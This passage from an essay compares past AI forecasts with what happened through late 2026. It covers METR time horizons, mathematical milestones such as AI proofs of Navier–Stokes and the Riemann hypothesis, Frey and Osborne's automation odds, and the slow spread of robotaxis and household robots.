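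The twenty-step model is also too simple. If mistakes came at random, at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours. METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at just over three hours. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the difference between success and failure came from the kind of task, which task length doesn't capture.

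*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Time horizons were still growing exponentially in some areas, but models were weaker where the work required judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so it may have improved coding and mathematics much faster than work that requires judgement. A single trend line would hide the order in which these abilities improved.

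The critic Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts from METR's measure imply horizons at 80% success that are 33 times longer than those OpenAI has found in its own research work, and 41 times longer than Google's. This does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because Naam's figures for METR are estimates converted from another index, and the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic marking. METR says that a horizon of eight hours would not mean AI could do a professional's day of work. So anyone who used the trend to forecast when AI would take over such work could have predicted too early a date, even if the trend continued exactly as they expected.

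### Bends in the trend

Extending a trend works only while its slope stays the same, and several slopes have changed recently. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own software. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February as it did between 2022 and 2025. Loss had been the steadiest measure in the field. The scaling laws may still hold, since they relate loss to computing power and data rather than to time, but forecasters cannot use them to predict how quickly a company will get more computing power or use it better.

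METR also found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the change. If so, practice on older data will be of limited help to forecasters. Someone who learned from 2022 to expect faster progress could have corrected for a constant bias, but it's much harder to correct for a rate that depends on how good each model is at building the next one.

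### The data behind the forecasts

Costa (2026) set out to predict AI milestones but found that too many of the necessary figures were missing from the public record. Costa's audit, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, uses data up to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 selected AI systems, which Costa stresses are not a complete list. Relating computing to ability requires both figures for the same system, and only seven of the 62 had both an estimate of training computing and a METR horizon. Companies had disclosed too little for anyone to estimate the training computing of 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open systems had a computing estimate, but none had a METR horizon.

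The largest gaps in the figures are for the newest closed models, which forecasters most want to know about, so a line fitted to the seven remaining points would mostly describe older models.

Costa also compared METR's old and new sets of tasks, using seven systems that METR had measured on both. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. On that estimate, a trend that doubled every seven months on the old tasks would double in less than six on the new ones, even with the same models. With so few systems, the true effect could be anywhere from very small to almost twice the estimate. But a forecaster who combines old and new measurements could mistake the change in tasks for faster progress.

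Of the 71 quantitative findings in the audit, 52 came from METR. If METR's choice of tasks is unrepresentative, all 52 share the same bias, and there are few findings from other sources to correct it. Only four of the 71 came from field experiments, which measure what happens when people use AI in real work. Epoch AI thought a similar shortage of real-world data had contributed to respondents in the AI Digest survey doing worse at forecasting AI's effects, because they had years of benchmark scores to extrapolate from but much less good data on AI's effects on the rest of the world.

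## Mathematics: forecasts compared with what AI did, 2021 to 2026

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to compare AI forecasts with what happened. Forecasters put dates on several famous goals, many wrote down their reasons, and AI has since reached some of the goals. Mathematicians can also usually agree on whether a proof is correct, while economists may argue for years about whether AI has raised productivity.

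### The Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, who have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal.

In the 2022 tournament that also covered MATH and MMLU, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing since late 2021 about whether AI would improve gradually, as Christiano expected, or in sudden leaps. In early 2022, Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gave AI an 8% chance of gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance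 above 16%.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

All of them would have done better by answering 50%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two, because he had thought the event twice as likely. An observer who began with even odds on whose view of AI was better should then have moved to two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. If AI had failed, the observer should have moved only slightly towards Christiano, who had put the chance of failure at 92%, compared with Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano planned to treat a gold medal as a sign that he had misjudged AI's speed, and wrote that it might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about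 as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

The medal is weaker evidence about whether progress comes in leaps. Google DeepMind's programs had missed gold by one point in 2024, so they needed only a small improvement to reach it. But general-purpose language models had been much further behind. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* put the best of them at two problems out of six on a similar American contest.

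Christiano gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest Olympiad problem and an 8% chance of winning a gold medal. A reader replied that AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because a problem that is hard for people may suit a machine. In 2024 Google DeepMind's programs solved a problem that only five human contestants solved, but they failed on two others and missed gold. The 2025 systems won gold without solving that year's hardest problem.

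### Ordinary language instead of formal proof

Some of the people who discussed the bet in 2022 had in mind a machine that worked in Lean, a programming language in which people write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. One commenter pointed out that a certain Olympiad problem would take a single line if somebody had written the right "tactic" in time. The commenter also worried that the organisers might accidentally set a problem close to something in Mathlib, Lean's library of computer-checked mathematics.

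The 2024 result was consistent with this. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved most of that year's problems with help from a separate geometry program, and it wrote its proofs in Lean. Like AlphaGo, it learned by trial and error, with Lean checking its steps. People first had to translate the contest problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them.

In 2025 the two companies instead used language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. Anyone who had expected a formal prover to win the first gold was wrong about the kind of system, though not by much. Later the same month, the start-up Harmonic announced a gold-level score with proofs written in Lean, so formal provers could reach that level too. But a model that reasons in English can be used for far more kinds of work than a program that writes only Lean.

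We can't tell whether the superforecasters made this error, because the tournament's question was about when AI would win gold, not what kind of AI would win it.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. A few weeks after the Olympiad golds, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. The median expert estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

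The experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. For 2040, the most optimistic tenth said 95% or more and the most pessimistic tenth said 10% or less.

In the reasons LEAP collected from panellists, the optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The optimists also pointed out that computers can check mathematics, and most of them expected gradual improvements to language models to be enough, especially with human help and tools such as Lean.

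Many doubters thought the Olympiad was a poor guide to whether AI could solve a Millennium problem. One, a mathematician, noted that a gifted teenager can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Others wrote that solving a Millennium problem would need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or "entirely new architectures". One expert said that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. Another quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the Millennium problems.

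### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

The first big result of 2026 concerned a geometry question that is not one of the Millennium problems. If you put *n* points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A straight row gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a way to scale the grid so that the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that nobody could do much better, and that the number of pairs would always grow more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for any positive δ, however small.

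On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved this. Points on Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with ones from more complicated number systems that have many more elements of length one, and used larger systems as the number of points grew. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ could be 0.014.

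Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and each gave their view of it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had included this one in a "Top 10" on 16 April to show that some of the problems were truly hard. He expected AI to make progress on a few of the ten eventually, but not as soon as a month later. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it.

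In July an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. Other people had verified it by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

In September, AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had used 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. The agents took 88 hours, and a different model took another 17 to formalize the proof in Lean.

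OpenAI had started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that they had worked on related problems for almost a year, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped to improve its models.

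The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it but had found a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. His timeline begins with an argument from OpenAI on 6 October, so the successful attempt took about six weeks. The groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib confirmed the proof the next day.

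### How the doubters' reasons held up

The evidence so far goes against the claim that AI would need an entirely new architecture. OpenAI said that its unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. Anthropic's Claude is also a language model. Outsiders can't inspect the unreleased versions, so they can't rule out that some new component helped, but neither company has described one.

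Several doubters had suggested *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine a neural network with software that follows exact logical rules. A language model that works with Lean arguably fits. For Navier–Stokes, though, OpenAI says the agents found a proof before another model translated it into Lean, so Lean seems to have confirmed the result rather than helped to find it.

The idea that AI could only apply known techniques held up better at first. Gowers proposed measuring how hard a proof is by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, his hints included looking for a counterexample, generalising Erdős's grid, and trying a sequence of ever larger number systems. He thought even the full list would be fairly short, because much of what the proof needed was already in the literature.

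But the LEAP expert had predicted results that top mathematicians would find very easy, and Noga Alon wrote that many excellent researchers had tried this problem and failed. Bloom explained that to find the construction, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with an approach that looked unpromising, and know a distant part of number theory. Several people among Alon and his colleagues thought AI had an advantage here because it has read so much and doesn't have to ration its time.

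In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight that nobody could schedule. Bloom's account suggests that patient work can sometimes replace insight, and companies can pay for AI to do that work. Willison calculated that the output of OpenAI's agents on all the problems they tried in September would have cost about $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's best released model.

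Gowers also thought it mattered that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He had at first misheard the news and believed that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved the conjecture instead.

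This explanation also fits the Jacobian conjecture and, to some extent, Navier–Stokes, since a single flow that breaks down would settle the question. It doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis, which makes a claim about infinitely many cases and turned out to be true. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky making a similar point. Until November, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

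Gowers had bet in May that progress would not level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The Riemann proof confirmed his view six months later.

The doubters may still have been right that a Millennium problem needed new ideas. If so, their mistake was to think that current AI could not have them. Alpöge writes that Claude astonished him dozens of times, and he gives one of its suggestions that he expects will amaze other mathematicians. Some of the ideas were Alpöge's own. He chose a simpler problem to start from and steered Claude towards the right version of the full problem, so the work was a collaboration, at least in its early stages. LEAP's question allowed for this by including substantial assistance.

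### How wrong were the dates?

As late as July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Just before the announcement, they expected it in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz. He warns that many forecasters on the site don't update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026.

A forecast with a median of 2035 still leaves some chance of a proof in 2026. If each year until 2035 has the same chance of producing a proof, provided none has been found earlier, the first year's chance is about 7%. A forecast made in July with a median of 2045 would, on the same assumption, have given a little over 1% to a proof by 20 November. That miss is hard to blame on bad luck, unless the forecast was simply out of date.

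Claude's forecast was no better. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude gave the hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being resolved within about 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The constant-rate forecaster with a median of 2035 would have given about 0.8%. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was failing to consider that somebody might be asking because the hypothesis had already been resolved.

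Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is about when an AI will settle a Millennium problem on its own. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030, but only 17 people had answered. The question requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a forecaster who expected AI to succeed in 2026 could still have given a later date.

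LEAP's 10% for 2027 is a better test because so many people answered. One event can't refute it, since things with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. The answers for 2030 differ enough to compare panellists roughly. Someone who initially trusted two panellists equally should now favour one who said 50% over one who said 10% by five to one, a stronger result than Yudkowsky's two to one. But this assumes that both were estimating when AI would solve a problem, and the question was about something slightly different.

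In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains the rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only helped, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely without AI. A solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030, which was twice the panel's median.

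So the answer for 2027 will be no, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The median expert, who said 10%, will get a nearly perfect score of 0.01. A panellist who foresaw what happened in 2026 but overlooked the waiting period and said 90% would get a much worse 0.81. A good score therefore won't show whether a forecaster had read the rules or doubted AI.

Many of those who gave low answers cited the waiting period. This partly excuses them, but the waiting period can't explain the median for 2027, because anyone who applied it strictly would have answered close to zero. At least half the experts must have overlooked it or expected an exception. For 2030, the waiting period makes the answers ambiguous. An answer of 20% could come from someone who was certain that AI would solve a problem by 2027 but gave the institute only a 20% chance of ruling in time, or from someone who expected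 a quick ruling but doubted that AI would solve a problem.

The answers for 2040 are easier to interpret, because a solution from as late as 2037 could still count. A quarter of the experts still put the chance below 30%. They probably thought the mathematics was too hard for AI, or would be for another decade.

Hassabis's forecast was closer than any of these medians. Press reports had identified Navier–Stokes as the problem he meant. He was wrong about which company would solve it, but his year and a half ended in July 2026, about two months before the proof.

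### Proof before understanding

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis only in Lean, in about 17 million lines (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). A computer had confirmed the proof, but nobody could explain why the hypothesis was true. Alpöge wrote that he was publishing a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that a version in words would have been unreadable "slop". He put that version at more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that he had padded it as a joke and that the real length was 60,000 (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

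The worry that computers will produce proofs people can't understand is an old one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The computer worked through more cases than a person could check, but mathematicians understood the proof's overall strategy. In 1993 Ronald Graham described something much closer to what happened. He told John Horgan of *Scientific American* that it would be very discouraging if a computer one day confirmed the Riemann hypothesis but told people they wouldn't be able to understand the proof.

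Some recent writers expected this too. *The Fate of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a short satirical story by the mathematician Richard Schwartz that was online by August 2026, has a travel influencer announce on New Year's Day 2032 that an AI has proved the hypothesis. The influencer posts a code that leads to a computer certificate of the proof, which took a team of AI agents two weeks. Schwartz was right about the agents and the certificate, but his date was five years too late. He was also wrong about the order. In the story, most other famous conjectures are resolved before the Riemann hypothesis, but the question of whether P equals NP, another Millennium problem, is still open.

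*Predictions*, an online record of one person's forecasts, gave a 60% chance that by 2030 there would be a proof people could not verify without AI, and a 25% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by 2035. People could disagree about whether a proof met the first forecast, because anyone can check a proof without understanding it by running Lean, which is an ordinary proof-checking program and not an AI.

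By contrast, LEAP's published summary of its panellists' reasons contains nothing about whether people would understand a solution. The panellists may well have thought about this, but LEAP's question was whether AI would solve a problem, and most people would assume that whoever solves a problem can explain the answer. This isn't strictly an unasked question, because Graham had thought of it 32 years earlier, but LEAP did not ask its panel about it.

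The missing explanation matters because mathematicians value these problems partly for what a solution would teach them. For example, when Larry Guth and Nets Katz solved a closely related Erdős problem, they introduced tools that others then used on many more problems. Bloom thought some colleagues might be disappointed that the unit distance result brought no powerful new tools for geometry, though it did show that number theory had more to offer there than anyone had suspected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that some mathematicians were excited after Navier–Stokes, while others feared that AI would weaken human understanding.

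Forecasters who expected a proof to bring understanding made an effect error if that understanding never comes, but were wrong only about speed if it comes late. Alpöge expected others to simplify his argument quickly, and by 25 November there was a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. The shorter program makes the proof easier to study but still doesn't explain it.

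In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as deliberately unhurried. On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that the new era had arrived "so suddenly". The institute called the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance and expected the route to human understanding to be arduous. It said its rules still depend on correctness and on the acceptance that comes from understanding. If mathematicians do not understand either proof until 2031, the answer to LEAP's question for 2030 will also be no.

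## Which jobs and uses came first

Other researchers tried to predict which jobs AI would take over. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and his colleague Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, estimated how likely computers were to become able to do the whole job in each of 702 American occupations. They gave mathematicians 4.7% and taxi drivers 89%. Their best-known finding is that 47% of American jobs were at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Companies now use enough AI for us to check which uses came first.

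### How Frey and Osborne set the odds

"The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, began with three obstacles to automating jobs. Computers lacked creative intelligence, the ability to have ideas that are new and valuable. They also lacked the social intelligence that people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others. And robots were poor at perception and manipulation, the recognising and handling of irregular objects in cluttered places.

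Frey and Osborne then worked with a group of machine learning researchers to pick the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They marked each one 1 if computers could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They also took nine ratings for every occupation from a US Labor Department database, such as how much originality, persuasion or finger dexterity it requires. Using a statistical model of how the ratings related to the 70 marks, they estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. They classed any occupation above 70% as high risk.

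To test the program, the researchers trained it on half of the marked occupations and had it predict the marks of the other half. Given one occupation marked 1 and one marked 0, it ranked them in the same order as the marks about 89% of the time. This shows that the marks were consistent, but not that they were correct, since nobody yet knew what computers would be able to do. Some of the program's predictions also disagreed with the marks. The researchers had been confident that computers could not replace waiters, and so far their judgement looks better than the program's, which gave waiters a 94% chance of automation.

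These odds have no deadline, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Frey and Osborne also declined to predict how many jobs employers would actually automate, which they said would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance. But they suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with transport, office and factory work going first and work that needs creative or social intelligence going last. They expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers with little education.

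| Occupation | Odds in 2013 | Related AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health counsellors | 0.5% | Many people confide in chatbots |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | Models draft most kinds of text |
| Painters, sculptors and illustrators | 4.2% | Models make pictures on request |
| Developers of software applications | 4.2% | Models write and test programs |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | Models have proved famous theorems |
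| Translators | 38% | Models translate most ordinary texts well |
| Housekeeping cleaners | 69% | Mostly robot vacuum cleaners |
| Taxi drivers | 89% | Robotaxis in some cities |
| Roofers | 90% | Little beyond prototypes |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | A few machines for single dishes |
| Telemarketers | 99% | Software makes sales calls |

People still do all of these jobs, so the low odds for writers and programmers could turn out to be right as forecasts about whole occupations. But the list is nearly the reverse of the order in which AI reached these kinds of work, except for taxi drivers and telemarketers.

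### Writing, drawing and programming

Frey and Osborne thought creative work was safe from automation because people can't explain what they value in a poem or a joke clearly enough for a programmer to encode it. That is still true, but developers got around it by training models on enormous numbers of texts and pictures that people had made, and then on people's choices between the models' answers.

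Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper came close to predicting this. They wrote that a computer would need knowledge as rich as a person's and a way to measure subtlety to make a subtle joke. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they wrote that both now existed.

The paper was even closer on programming. It predicted that algorithms would eventually learn from large databases of code to write programs that met a person's specification, which is roughly how coding models work. It also suggested that computers might soon be able to do most of a software engineer's work. Yet its table gives application developers a 4.2% chance of automation, probably because the job has a high rating for originality. Developers who looked up their job in the table without reading the discussion would have come away with the opposite impression.

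All of these uses are now common. Google's Gemini app reached a billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). OpenAI and a group of economists found that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025. Nearly 80% of their conversations were about writing, practical advice or looking things up. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, but programmers often use other tools. In a 2025 survey by the website Stack Overflow, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professionals used them daily. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, users made more than 700 million images in about a week.

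In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne gave up only part of their claim about creativity. They accepted that AI could recombine existing ideas, and thought it might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. They argued that AI does best when developers know what to optimise for, which nobody does when the goal is something entirely new. They also suspected that language models were already near their limit.

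Results in mathematics have since contradicted them on both points. A proof can be entirely new and still have a clear test of success. Their claim may still hold for art, which has no such test. Their example was Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he presented as a sculpture, and it is hard to think of a score that would have led a machine to it.

### Conversation and companionship

In 2013 Frey and Osborne thought chat programs failed because they lacked human common sense, which somebody would have to supply and which is hard to put into words. Language models picked up much of it from ordinary text. In 2023 Frey and Osborne revised their view and wrote that AI can potentially do any task people can do remotely. They still expected people to keep doing work that depends on trust and meeting in person.

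Many people now also use AI for company. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Companionship seems to be a small part of general chatbot use. In the ChatGPT study, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play.

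Frey and Osborne could not have predicted the use of AI for companionship with their method, because they rated only occupations that existed in 2010, and friendship isn't an occupation. The closest occupations they rated were counsellors and social workers, whose estimated odds of automation were among the lowest. But a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot at midnight isn't choosing it over a trained counsellor, because no counsellor is available. Other people had already thought of AI companionship. In the film *Her*, which came out the same year as their study, a man falls in love with his computer's operating system.

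Companionship also needed less ability than the ratings implied. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

### Robotaxis

Between 2015 and 2020, people in the car industry made confident predictions about self-driving cars. In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expected complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals carrying paying passengers by 2021. The same year John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, said most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars within five years and private car ownership would all but end in large American cities by 2025. In 2018 Waymo, Google's sister company, planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguars to its fleet over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. In 2019 Musk promised that Tesla would have more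 than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Robotaxis therefore arrived roughly when the optimists had predicted, but not in large numbers. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with a public service in September 2026. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California that month, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The million daily trips planned in 2018 would be about twenty times the California figure.

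The optimists were mostly wrong about speed, since they expected computers to drive taxis and computers now do. They also got some details wrong. Musk expected a software update to turn private owners' cars into robotaxis, while Waymo runs its own fleet, with laser sensors, detailed maps and staff who help the cars remotely. Hubbard reports about four remote assistance stops for every 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026. Zimmer's forecast about car ownership was wrong about the technology's effects, at least so far.

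Growth in robotaxi use can lag behind progress in AI. Robotaxis provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel predicted 7.3% for 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. The superforecaster Dan Mayland predicted 2.2%, which would require it to double every year. He thought other forecasters were linking robotaxis too closely to progress in AI. In his view, AI gains abilities quickly but companies put them to use slowly, because they have to build cars and deal with regulators one city at a time. Waymo's rides in California grew 50% in the year to September 2026, slower than either forecast requires, but the national figure also includes cities where the service started from nothing.

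The California figures also show that regulation, and not only ability, can delay a use. Waymo could not sell rides in Sacramento or San Diego until the state's regulator approved its expansion there in August 2026, whatever its cars could do before then. In October it opened its services in San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa to anyone with the app (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it was adding nearly 250 square miles of territory across five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

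Cost and demand matter as well. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Nearly half the miles that Waymo's cars drove in California that quarter had no passenger aboard. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including that the fleet had grown faster than the number of customers. Waymo had also stopped using freeways for more than two months, and rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August before rising to 357,000 in September. Someone who saw only the ride counts might mistake the summer drop for a slowdown in AI.

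### Hands and homes

Of the obstacles to automation, perception and manipulation has held up best. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that engineers were unlikely to overcome it fully in the next decade or two. They considered homes especially difficult for robots because of the clutter and irregular objects.

Their odds barely reflect this, and as with programming, the paper's discussion was a better forecast than its table. High-risk occupations averaged 36 out of 100 for manual dexterity, and low-risk ones averaged 22. The program had learned that jobs needing little originality or persuasion were easy to automate, and many of those are manual jobs. So roofers and cooks got odds of 90% or more, even though the paper named skilled handling as one of the main obstacles to automation.

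The paper's outlook for cheap general-purpose robots was also too hopeful. Its example was Baxter, a $22,000 two-armed robot that workers taught by guiding it through the movements of a job. Baxter's maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018.

The household robots in wide use in 2026 still do one chore each, such as vacuuming or mowing the lawn. General-purpose household robots are at an early commercial stage. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. When NEO can't do a chore on its own, a 1X employee can steer it remotely while watching through its cameras. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee by 2022, but this had still not happened by 2026.

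Engineers can sometimes avoid the obstacle by changing the surroundings. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, stuck bar codes on warehouse floors so that its robots could always determine their location. In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne recalled that nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Cities instead replaced gas lamps with electric ones and eventually switched them on from substations. Even someone with a perfect understanding of robots would have misjudged the future of the lamplighter's job in 1880 by asking when a machine could do its tasks.

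### Why did desk work come before housework?

The best-known explanation comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers call this *Moravec's paradox*.

Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it feels hard because people have not yet evolved to do it well. A task that feels effortless may therefore require far more computation than one that feels difficult.

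A rival explanation is the supply of training data. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that machine translation had succeeded because people translate documents every day, which gives computers examples to learn from, even though translation is harder than many tasks computers did worse. On this view, AI learned to write and draw early because the internet is full of text and pictures, and it has been slow to learn to fold shirts because there is no similarly large record of the forces people apply with their hands.

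Another factor is how easily a computer can check an answer. In 2025 Jason Wei, who had earlier written about emergent abilities, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he called the "verifier's law."

The table below applies the three explanations to seven tasks, listed in the order AI first did them well. Some entries are rough. Driving, for instance, is a modern activity that depends on very old abilities.

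| Task | Year | Recent human skill? | Plentiful examples? | Easy for a computer to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photos | 2015 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driving a taxi in one area | 2020 | No | Only after years of collecting | Partly |
| Writing simple programs | 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing fluent text on request | 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drawing pictures on request | 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
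| Proving Olympiad problems | 2025 | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Folding laundry at a worker's speed | Not yet | No | No | Partly |

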